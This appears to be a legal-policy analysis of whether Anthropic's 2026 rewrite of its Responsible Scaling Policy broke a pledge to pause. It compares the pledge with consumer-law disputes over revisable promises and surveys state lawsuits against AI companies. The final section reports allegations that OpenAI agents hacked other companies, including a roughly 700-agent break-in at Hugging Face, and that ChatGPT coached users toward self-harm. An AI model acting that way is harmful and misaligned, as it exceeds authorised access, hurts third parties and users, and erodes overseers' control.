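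Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, identified the problem more than a year before the rewrite. In a review of the policy, he wrote that the way Anthropic presented it was misleading in practice, at least to the AI safety community. He thought the launch post's claim that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause might be technically true. But some people had taken such statements to mean that Anthropic would pause until its safeguards were good enough, and he didn't think it would. He suspected that many Anthropic employees hadn't thought about this and expected the company to be more cautious than was plausible.

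Greenblatt's review gives some support to both sides. He noticed the gap, so a careful reader could find it from public information. But he also reported, before anyone could complain of a broken promise, that other people in a well-informed community had missed it. He gave an impression rather than a count, so we can't tell whether those people were a tenth of the policy's specialist readers or most of them.

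### What employees said in private

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". The phrase alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. Applied to Anthropic, it suggests the company had deliberately made itself unable to give in when a pause became expensive.

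Habryka believed that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and the conversations began when he questioned its employees about it. Many denied that the company had made that promise. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. He also recalls employees saying that they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their systems from state-backed hackers.

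This is the most detailed account of what Anthropic's staff told outsiders, and part of it has support from inside the company. In his February post about the rewrite, Karnofsky wrote that staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at higher capability levels. He saw no plausible way to do that within about two years except by pausing, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Employees who understood the policy this way could easily have told Habryka that they were ready to pause.

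The account also has weaknesses. Habryka was recalling private conversations, some of them perhaps more than two years old, and he didn't name the employees. He is a critic who thinks Anthropic should stop scaling. The image of the mast may not have come from the employees, because Karnofsky had used it in the post Habryka was replying to.

The word "binding" is also ambiguous. An employee who used it might have meant that Anthropic would obey the policy as long as it was in force, or that it wouldn't change the policy to avoid a pause. Habryka is clear that nobody told him the commitment depended on other companies adopting similar ones, but he accepts that some employees said they would revise the policy as they learned more about what worked. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's staff left out this condition than that they hid the possibility of revision. Like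 the policy itself, they may have mentioned revision in a way that suggested improving the safeguards rather than removing the pause.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, confirms much of this. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the 2026 policy reflects. He thinks this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those who acted poorly. His account is valuable evidence because he supports the new policy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his employer's mistakes.

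Thomas thinks the critics took Hubinger's 2023 comments out of context, and he denies that anyone at Anthropic had privately settled how strong a "commitment" was. He says the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities". If he is right, it would be hard to prove that the company knew its pledge was weaker than it sounded. A fraud claim would require that proof, but a consumer law claim would not.

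Mowshowitz asks whether senior employees such as Hubinger were under a false impression themselves, in which case Anthropic benefited from their sincerity. Habryka doubts that they were, because he believes they helped draft the policy. The answer matters mostly for deciding whether there was fraud, since a sincere employee can mislead a listener just as much as an insincere one.

Anthropic could object that none of these people spoke for the company, and Karnofsky wrote that his views were his own. But in American federal courts, an opponent can generally use an employee's statement against a company if the employee made it while working there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job. Karnofsky's main job was the RSP, so a court would probably admit his post. It is less clear whether a court would admit an engineer's reassurance to an acquaintance at a party, and even if it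 did, the remark would be harder to treat as Anthropic's own promise to the public.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky admits that the policy easily gave the impression of a unilateral promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. His admission is strong evidence for the same reason as Thomas's. He also recalls that in 2023, when he was helping METR develop the general idea of such policies, many people assumed their purpose was to bring about a voluntary pause and criticised the idea as unrealistic. These critics understood the pledge as a promise to pause but didn't expect companies to keep it, so they were hardly deceived.

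His arguments in Anthropic's defence need more caution, because he works for the company and is married to its president. He thinks people should have expected large changes, because other projects he had worked on changed until they were almost unrecognisable and a completely new kind of risk policy was likely to do the same. He says he would never have agreed that only the details would change.

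That may be a fair description of what Karnofsky expected, but he knew how experimental the project was. Readers had to rely on a document in which Anthropic forecast that most updates would be incremental. A LessWrong commenter called aysja replied that people had understandably expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the pause commitments altogether. Mowshowitz agrees. He also thought the footnote about rivals in the second version of the policy presented competition as an emergency exception, not as a general condition on the pledge. Both were writing with hindsight, but their reading fits the forecast in the 2023 text.

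Karnofsky's earlier writing gives him a better argument. Before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025, he proposed in a report on if-then commitments that companies include "escape clauses", which would let a company stop following its commitments if a developer that didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. METR wrote in its first post on the subject, which he helped to shape, that a company using such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was clear and consistent about this, and contrasts him with the employees who made the policy sound unconditional.

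A specialist who knew this literature had good reason to ask whether Anthropic's pledge depended on what its rivals did. But she would also have noticed that Anthropic's 2023 exception, for extreme emergencies, was much narrower, and she might reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had considered the broader clause and chosen to promise more. Most other readers would never have seen Karnofsky's report.

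Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy "anytime", because the rewrite was a long and difficult process. This is evidence that the pledge had some force inside the company. But readers couldn't see that difficulty or judge how long it would last, and Karnofsky says he would like future revisions to be somewhat easier.

### Who acted on the pledge

Aysja wrote that many people had relied on the promise to pause, including in career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but said he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Most of what he had seen was the quotation from Hubinger.

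According to Mowshowitz, the University of Cambridge AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh believed that Anthropic or its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation, among other things. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that the company had also used the pledge to attract investors, but said he couldn't confirm it.

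Thomas replied that he expected some employees had used the pledge to dismiss critics. He said it "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier. On regulation, he said the intention had been to make strict rules more likely by showing that such commitments worked in practice. He declined to discuss fundraising, except to note that Anthropic's first large investment round came well before the policy.

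The answer about recruitment is the best available evidence that the pledge influenced a decision that mattered to somebody, but neither aysja nor Ó hÉigeartaigh names anyone who took a job they would have refused without the pledge. Ruben Bloom, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, comes closer to first-hand evidence, though he doesn't say what he did as a result of what he heard. He says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 not to worry so much because the company was committed to staying behind the frontier, and that the RSP later replaced that commitment as the reason to trust the company.

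A reader of Mowshowitz's blog commented that after the rewrite he no longer took Anthropic's statements at face value. He would rather assume the worst than rely on a firm commitment to pause and end up "devastated". He had evidently believed the pledge, though we can't tell from an anonymous comment how he came to believe it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, said he had never had any confidence in the policy and so didn't feel betrayed.

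Thomas also revealed that employees had wide access to early discussions of something like the new policy by January 2025. A recruit who joined that summer could have read the public commitment in the published policy while her future colleagues were discussing how to replace it. But Mowshowitz says he confirmed that the board approved the change only "very recently" before publication, which weakens any claim that the decision was already final when Anthropic sold shares privately in September 2025.

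The people who have said the most about the pledge are mostly researchers, recruits and policy specialists, who get the least help from consumer and securities law. There is almost no comparable evidence about ordinary subscribers. If most subscribers had never heard of the RSP, they had no false belief about it, and the specialists' complaints can't be treated as theirs.

### How journalists described it

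Most people who knew of the pledge probably learned about it from the news. Coverage of the February rewrite treated the original as a firm promise. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was dialling back its commitments. *TIME* reported that the company was dropping the "central pledge" of its main safety policy, and that in 2023 it had promised never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Mowshowitz, who collects these reports, says that nearly all the mainstream coverage described the change this way.

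Experts whom reporters consulted described the old policy in similar terms. In AI Now Institute's *anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its ai peers*, the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, said the policy meant that if Anthropic thought its tools' capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf was harsher, saying in AI Now Institute's *ai company anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policies had always paid too little attention to present-day harms. Khlaaf plainly hadn't trusted the pledge to keep people safe, but West's summary shows that an informed reader could reduce it to one unconditional sentence.

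News reports are useful evidence because journalists are practised readers with no stake in the forum's disputes. But they were writing about the removal of the promise, which gave them a reason to present the original as absolute, since that makes the reversal a better story. *TIME*'s word "guarantee" is also stronger than anything in the bold sentence of the 2023 policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Articles from 2023 would be better evidence, particularly if they didn't mention the procedure for amending the policy.

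The rewrite didn't fully correct the public description either. Seven months later, in September 2026, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the RSP as a policy that "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". This isn't false, since Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving its competitors. But readers couldn't have learned from the article that the promise doesn't apply in a close race with careless rivals.

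### Investors, officials and the public offering

Public officials objected to Anthropic's plan to sell shares, though their objections were not about the power to amend the RSP. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office oversees the city's pension funds, asked the company to pause the offering until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The city already had a stake in Anthropic of less than $10 million through private markets, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*.

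Eastmoney's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026) reports that Levine cited a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the whole industry to slow down, and argued that the company should show the same caution in timing its offering. Anthropic then contacted him, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that in November, officials from five Democratic-led states asked the company to explain how its warnings about catastrophic risk were compatible with going public.

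These requests are evidence that an institutional investor and several state officials cared about safety when they assessed the company, which would help show materiality. They are weak evidence that anyone misunderstood the pledge. Levine reportedly complained that Anthropic was moving too fast for a company with its stated fears, not that he had bought shares believing it would pause. By October 2026 he could also have read the revised policy.

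The broadest public accusation came on November 18, the day before the shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center cited Anthropic's removal in February of its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, as well as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe.

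The variety of signatories shows that the criticism had spread well beyond the forum where it began. But they endorsed a short text, and we can't tell from their signatures whether any of them had read the RSP in 2023 or believed it. The word "quietly" also doesn't fit the February rewrite well, since Anthropic announced it and national newspapers covered it. It better fits the smaller amendments of 2024 and 2025, but those did not remove the pause.

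Anthropic's public answers to criticism of its safety record have been general. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson told City AM that the company had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. At the market debut on November 19, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Neither statement is about what readers of the 2023 pledge had believed. A regulator with the power to demand documents could find better evidence in Anthropic's recruitment emails, presentations to investors and answers to customers' safety questionnaires, which would show what the company told particular people about the pledge before they made a decision.

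## How courts and regulators have judged comparable pledges

No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer misled people about its freedom to change a safety pledge. Companies in other industries have been making revisable promises about customers' data, phone bills and carbon emissions for much longer, and some of these promises have led to complaints, lawsuits and settlements. The laws differ, and in several disputes the company settled before anyone ruled, so the outcomes wouldn't bind a court considering an AI pledge. They still give some idea of what courts and regulators look for when they judge such promises.

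### A privacy policy with a clause about changes

Gateway Learning sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme to parents through its website. In its December 2001 privacy policy, it promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. Under the heading "Will this policy change?", it also promised to notify customers of any material change, on the site or by email, and then let them opt out.

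In April 2003 the company began renting out customers' names, addresses and purchase histories, together with their children's age ranges and genders. It left the old promise on its website until June 20, when it posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. It didn't point out that anything had changed.

In its complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting out their data despite promising not to, deceived them again by failing to notify them of material changes to its policy as promised, and acted unfairly by applying the new policy to data it had collected under the old one. Gateway settled, and according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the order required the company to get customers' express consent before applying any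 future material change to data it already held, and to pay over the $4,608 it had made from the rentals.

Gateway's policy covered changes under their own heading, so the FTC didn't accuse the company of hiding its power to make them. But the clause didn't excuse what Gateway did. Gateway had told customers they could opt out of a change, while the FTC required the company to get their opt-in consent. The company could still adopt a looser policy for data it collected later.

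A person who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of its promise to pause is in a somewhat similar position to those parents, since she gave something up and can't easily get it back. The FTC's solution wouldn't help her, though. Gateway could keep the old promise for old data and apply the new policy to the rest, but Anthropic can't pause for the people it hired in 2024 and carry on for everyone else.

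In February 2024 FTC staff cited the Gateway case in a warning to AI companies. The staff thought some developers might be tempted to loosen their privacy policies quietly to get more training data, and wrote that telling users about such a change only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" may be unfair or deceptive. Neither adjective fits Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) well, because the company announced the change and applied the new rules to its later decisions, not to anything readers had already handed over. The staff were writing only about data, but their reasoning would apply more closely to a developer that deleted a promise to pause from its website without telling anyone.

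### T-Mobile's price guarantee

In January 2017 the American mobile network T-Mobile announced that it "will never change the price you pay" for its T-Mobile ONE plan, and said that only the customer could change it. A separate FAQ limited this promise to paying a customer's final monthly bill if T-Mobile raised the price and the customer left because of it.

In May 2024 T-Mobile raised the price of many older plans, typically by $5 a line a month, or $240 a year for a family of four. Customers complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. According to Labaton, a law firm that represents claimants, T-Mobile replied that the guarantee had only ever covered the final month's charge.

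A customer who reads "we will never raise your price" expects a stable price. On T-Mobile's account, she had only a small payment for leaving, which is a different promise rather than the same one with an exception. Some customers sued in a New Jersey federal court in July 2024, alleging that T-Mobile's terms specifically excluded price-lock plans from its general right to change its services. If so, a careful customer who checked the amendment clause would have become more confident in the promise.

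The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulator, considered a similar offer that summer. It reviews national advertisements and recommends changes, which companies follow voluntarily. T-Mobile's competitor AT&T had challenged its "Price Lock" claim for home internet. T-Mobile had explained in text below the claim, rather than on another page, that customers would get their last month free if the company ever raised their rate. The NAD still found the advertisements misleading because that text contradicted the main message. It recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim or explain the policy within it (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue or Modify 'Price Lock' Claim*, 2024). T-Mobile agreed to comply but maintained that its advertisements had communicated the "generous terms" appropriately.

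New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reached a settlement with T-Mobile over the older guarantee on October 20, 2026. Hooke (2026) reports in *T-Mobile settlement that could give New Yorkers $38M in reimbursements* that New Yorkers signed up for about 252,957 of the guaranteed plans between January and April 2017. James's office took the view that hidden disclaimers can't excuse misleading promises under New York law, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Some T-Mobile customers may finally get something back*. The office valued the benefits to customers at more than $38 million, and T-Mobile also agreed to pay the state $98,834.

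The terms are more modest than that total suggests. Customers who stay will keep their current price until at least 2029, although T-Mobile had pledged never to change it. Customers who have already upgraded to 5G and decide to leave will get their last month's payment back, which is roughly what the list of questions and answers originally offered. Customers still using 4G phones get a better choice of options, including a new phone worth $250. Because T-Mobile settled, no court ruled on the attorney general's view of hidden disclaimers, though disregarding that view was expensive for the company.

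In 2026, T-Mobile also began retiring some old plans and moving their subscribers to newer ones (Kerns, 2026, *The FCC is getting involved with T-Mobile's forced plan migrations*). According to the technology site PhoneArena, charges for voice lines will rise by up to $6, and the new plans come with a five-year price pledge. T-Mobile had said that customers with true lifetime guarantees wouldn't be affected, but some customers who believe they had one dispute this. Once a company retires a plan, its promise about that plan's price no longer applies to anything. An AI developer can do something similar by redefining the capability that triggers a pause.

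PhoneArena reports that anyone who agreed to use T-Mobile's service after May 15, 2023 gave up the right to join a class action. Such waivers don't bind an attorney general, who can act for all of a company's customers in the state.

### JBS and the plan that didn't exist yet

JBS, the world's largest meat producer, announced in 2021 that it was "committing to be net zero by 2040", meaning it would cut its greenhouse gas emissions and offset the rest. It also told the public that anything less was not an option. The Institute for Agriculture & Trade Policy, a non-profit, challenged the claims before the National Advertising Division (NAD).

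JBS answered that its net zero claims were aspirations. Kelley Drye's *NARB Agrees Advertiser Can’t Support Aspirational Net Zero Claims* recounts the company's argument that consumers wouldn't expect much progress toward a target 17 years away. JBS had made efforts to work out its current emissions and had set a date for submitting a detailed roadmap to outside reviewers.

The NAD accepted that a company may advertise an aspiration. But if the aspiration has a measurable outcome, the company must show that it is "not merely illusory" and provide evidence of the steps it is taking, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advertising Aspirations for Reducing Environmental Impact*. The National Advertising Review Board (NARB), which hears appeals, agreed in June 2023 that JBS had failed this test. It thought consumers would take the claims to mean that JBS was already carrying out a documented plan that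 someone had evaluated and found likely to work, but JBS was still exploring what to do.

The NARB objected to what JBS left out when it made the commitment, not to the possibility that it might change its mind. JBS didn't disclose how little it had to support the commitment, and a reader of the word "committing" would naturally assume it had more. Manatt's *NAD Finds Net Zero Claims by JBS Unsupported* notes that the NAD left the company free to describe its research into reducing emissions.

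New York's attorney general sued JBS in February 2024, alleging among other things that it had failed to follow the recommendations. A judge dismissed the complaint in January 2025 but allowed the state to amend it. That November, JBS settled for $1.1 million and agreed to describe net zero by 2040 as a goal or ambition, not as a pledge or commitment. Anthropic already makes the same distinction in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it says its public goals are "not hard commitments", but its 2023 promise to pause began with "we commit".

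To support that promise under the NARB's test, Anthropic would need evidence that it had prepared for a pause. The company had said it would manage its finances so that it could afford one. A tribunal would want to see whether anybody had worked out how long the money would last and what would happen to customers during the pause. Written plans, if they exist, would help Anthropic a great deal. Without them, the pledge would look more like JBS's, even if the people who drafted it were sincere.

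### KLM and the cost of being vague

The Dutch campaign group FossielVrij sued the airline KLM over 19 environmental statements, many from a campaign called "Fly Responsibly". KLM had told passengers it was working toward a more sustainable future for flying. It had also invited them to reduce the effect of their own flights by contributing to tree planting or the cost of alternative fuel.

On March 20, 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that 15 of the 19 KLM statements were misleading. Some were too vague about the supposed environmental benefit. Others made tree planting and alternative fuel sound too beneficial, when the court said they reduced the harm from flying only marginally. So KLM had mostly left out the size of the effect. The court didn't order a correction, because KLM had stopped using the advertisements. It said the airline could keep telling customers about its ambitions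 as long as it was honest and specific.

The KLM judgment has less to do with revisability than the T-Mobile dispute does, since much of it concerned what KLM's measures were achieving at the time. It is more useful on vagueness, which the Amsterdam court treated as part of what was wrong with KLM's statements. In American law, a general statement of good intentions is often puffery, and the insurer Cigna defeated a suit over its code of ethics on that ground. A developer that replaced "we will pause" with "we are working toward safer AI" might therefore reduce its legal risk in New York but not in Amsterdam.

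### Santos and an audience of investors

In 2020 the Australian gas producer Santos published targets to cut emissions from its operations and the energy it bought by 26 to 30 per cent by 2030, and to bring them to net zero by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), an activist group that owned Santos shares, sued the company in 2021. *ACCR v Santos* (Turnbull, Button and colleagues, 2026) lists the documents at issue as an investor day presentation, an annual report and a climate report. ACCR argued that the plan rested on assumptions that Santos hadn't disclosed and had no reasonable basis for, including some about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground.

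Justice Markovic of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed ACCR's whole case against Santos on February 17, 2026, after 13 days of hearings, and ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Australian law treats a statement about the future as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for making it. HopgoodGanim's *Federal Court dismisses greenwashing challenge* explains that the court looked for those grounds in records from the time, such as technical and commercial analysis and internal decisions. Santos had such records, and it had also told readers that its plans depended on future technology, markets and regulation. Clifford Chance's *Australian court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* (2026) treats that disclosure as central to the result.

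The judge also found that a reasonable member of Santos's intended audience would realise that the company's pathway to net zero might have to change over 20 years (quoted in AICD's *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*). Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* argues that the decision falls short on corporate accountability, but predicts that the standard for such claims will rise.

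Santos is the most helpful of these disputes for an AI developer. It supports the argument that informed readers expect a long-term plan to change and that a company needn't spell out every assumption. Anthropic could add that its first policy was openly experimental and that many of its readers were specialists.

However, the judge's remark was about the pathway, and Santos could change how it cut emissions while still aiming for net zero in 2040. When Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause, it gave up the action that was supposed to follow if its tests and safeguards fell short. Santos also depended on technology and regulation that it didn't control, whereas a company can stop training a model whenever it decides to, even if stopping is expensive.

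### The new European rule on promises about the future

EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, amends the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices to set conditions in advance for claims to consumers about a company's future environmental performance. The company must have clear, objective and verifiable commitments that anyone can look up, set out in a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources needed to meet them. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. A claim that doesn't meet these conditions is misleading if it is likely to affect what an average consumer buys.

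JBS's exploratory work would clearly have failed this standard. A company that has met it can still change its plan later, but would find it hard to do so quietly, because it has published its targets and an outsider is checking them.

The directive doesn't apply to AI safety pledges, because it covers only environmental claims. If the EU adopted the same rule for safety, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy would do fairly well on publicity and detail. It would do worse on independent checking, at least of amendments, because the company's own board approved them and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could only advise. The directive's definition of an environmental claim includes claims about a company as well as its products. A safety version would need the same scope, because a promise to pause is about the company's conduct rather than the chatbot a customer is using today.

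### The outcomes compared

| Dispute | Pledge | What the company left out or made hard to find | What the decision-maker asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway Learning, FTC (2004) | No sharing of personal data without consent | Notice that it had changed the policy | Did it keep its promises, and could it apply new terms to old data? | Settlement; consent needed for material changes affecting old data |
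| T-Mobile ONE, New York (2026) | The price will never change | The remedy for an increase was one month's bill | Did the offer mislead buyers despite the fine print? | Settlement worth more than $38 million to customers |
| T-Mobile "Price Lock", NAD (2024) | A locked price for home internet | Nothing, but the text below the claim contradicted it | What was the main message? | Recommendation to drop or rewrite the claim; T-Mobile complied |
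| JBS, NAD and NARB (2023) | Net zero by 2040 | It had no finished plan | Did the claim imply a plan, and was there one? | Recommendation to drop the claims |
| JBS, New York (2024–2025) | Net zero by 2040 | As above | Did the claims mislead consumers? | First complaint dismissed; later settlement for $1.1 million |
| KLM, Amsterdam (2024) | More sustainable flying | How little its measures achieved | Were the claims specific and accurate? | 15 of 19 statements misleading; no correction ordered |
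| Santos, Australia (2026) | Net zero by 2040 | Some of its assumptions, according to ACCR | Were there reasonable grounds, and what would the audience understand? | Case dismissed |

JBS and Santos are the most useful comparison because they made nearly the same promise with the same deadline and got opposite results. Santos could produce analysis from the time it set its targets, while JBS was still deciding how to proceed. But Santos was also writing mainly for investors and JBS for the general public, and the two tribunals applied different rules. We can't tell how much the plan and the audience each contributed to the different results. A developer would be wise to assume it needs a real plan even if its readers are experts, since the Australian court examined Santos's grounds as well as its audience.

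Specific pledges didn't reliably fare better or worse than vague ones. T-Mobile made a very definite promise, and it led to an expensive settlement. Santos gave percentages and dates and won. KLM was vague and mostly lost. A specific promise is easier to check, so whether it helps or hurts a company depends on whether the company can support it.

Where a company puts a qualification matters less than whether it contradicts the promise. T-Mobile moved its explanation from a separate list to the text below the claim, and the NAD still objected, because a price that can rise isn't locked. Santos's statement that its plans depended on technology and markets was compatible with its target. By this standard, "we may revise our tests" is compatible with a promise to pause, but "our board may cancel the pause at any time" comes close to contradicting it. A company that wanted to keep that power would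 do better to state it in the promise itself, as the NAD told T-Mobile to do.

Seven outcomes are too few to establish a rule, particularly as enforcers tend to pick cases they expect to win. None of the companies was faulted merely for keeping an undisclosed power to change its mind. Gateway broke a promise while it was still in force, JBS lacked a plan, and KLM exaggerated what it was already doing. The T-Mobile ONE dispute comes closest. New York complained that the offer had misled people when they signed up in 2017 because T-Mobile had kept the power to raise the price. The problem came to light when the price went up seven years later.

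### How far the comparison with AI pledges goes

A price guarantee like T-Mobile's, like a promise to pause, is worth most when the company would most like to withdraw it. Anthropic was more open than T-Mobile, however, because it warned its first readers that its policy would evolve.

The comparison with T-Mobile is weaker when it comes to what people bought. T-Mobile customers paid for a phone plan with a fixed price, so nobody needed a survey to show that the price mattered to them, and their loss was easy to calculate at $5 a line each month. Someone who read Anthropic's policy may have bought nothing, and subscribers' bills didn't rise when the company rewrote the policy.

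The JBS and KLM cases narrow this gap a little. Reaching net zero would not change how JBS's steak tastes, yet the NARB and New York's attorney general both treated the company's future conduct as something buyers might care about. But JBS and KLM advertised their claims to potential customers. Anthropic put its promise to pause in a long technical policy and a launch post, and told the British government about it, which looks much less like selling.

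Anthropic can argue that keeping its policy unchanged might leave the world less safe, a justification T-Mobile did not have for changing its prices. That could be a good reason to change the policy, but it has little bearing on how its first readers understood it.

A safety pledge comes much closer to these cases when a developer uses it to sell a product. If Anthropic printed "we commit to pause" on the page where businesses compare subscription plans, it would be making the promise to customers as they chose what to buy. A rival could then ask the NAD to review the claim, as AT&T did with T-Mobile's.

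## Suits and statutes aimed at AI companies' safety statements

At least ten state attorneys general sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and campaign groups and subscribers have sued other developers, including Anthropic. The plaintiffs mostly allege that a product was dangerous, that a company described its testing falsely, or that it admitted only some of what had gone wrong. In the reported allegations, no plaintiff accuses a developer of concealing its power to rewrite a safety pledge, though two cases come close to doing so. No case appears to have reached judgment, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what the companies did remain unproven.

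### Florida and the promise of computing power

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1 under a state law against statements and omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, overstated what it could do, gave it false human characteristics, claimed it went through adequate safety testing, and failed to warn of its dangers. The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

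The claim about testing is the most relevant to pledges because Florida supports it partly with OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The state alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and employees were dismayed that the company treated its new framework as an afterthought. If Florida proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI neglected rules that were still in force, and OpenAI's freedom to amend those rules would not be a defense.

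Florida comes closer to the question of revisability when it alleges that Altman pledged 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to keep very capable AI from turning against people. The team allegedly received 1 to 2 per cent, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

OpenAI's announcement of July 2023 was narrower than Florida's summary. The company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years. If it had 100 units of computing power that month and 400 a year later, the promised 20 units would be only 5 per cent of the later total. If OpenAI meant to spread those 20 units over four years, the team would get 5 units a year, or 1.25 per cent of the later total. Florida's figures therefore don't prove a breach by themselves, though many readers probably expected more than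 OpenAI had literally promised.

The announcement also gave no procedure for changing the commitment, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year commitment. A state could argue that OpenAI misled people by not mentioning that it might end the work whenever it chose. Florida hasn't made that argument. It recounts the episode as an example of Altman's bad management and doesn't include the pledge in its list of deceptive statements, although the list isn't exhaustive.

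Florida treats OpenAI's founding promise similarly. In 2015 OpenAI said that the need to make money would not constrain it. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and in 2025 it removed the caps. Florida alleges that Altman used the promise of a pure nonprofit to attract scientists, who took significant pay cuts. Those scientists have a complaint much like that of a recruit who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause, but Florida is suing on behalf of ChatGPT users.

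### Eight more states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their suits on October 14, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states coordinated, shared the same lawyers and used long identical passages. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent investigations would be.

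The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). This accusation, which is close to Florida's wording, is that OpenAI falsely described its existing practice. Iowa focuses more on missing warnings and restrictions, especially for children, as Opsahl (2026) explains in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. That theory depends on an omission, but it is easier for a state to argue than it would be for a critic of a safety pledge, because offering teenagers a chatbot already implies that it is reasonably safe for them.

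Much of the rest of the states' case concerns OpenAI's conduct. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI created agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) that hacked into other companies. If a court accepts these claims, OpenAI will have to do more than improve its disclosures.

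Some of the states also want a court to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would resemble a promise to pause, except that OpenAI's board couldn't amend it. To get it, the states would probably need to win their claims about unsafe conduct, not only those about misleading statements.

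OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also says that it has been reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July incident, in which its agents broke into another AI company. The Associated Press notes that the states' allegations may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current product is less dangerous.

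These cases may settle before a court rules on what OpenAI's statements implied. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle nearly every state's claims about teenagers' use of social media, which ended a trial.

### California's two numbers

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

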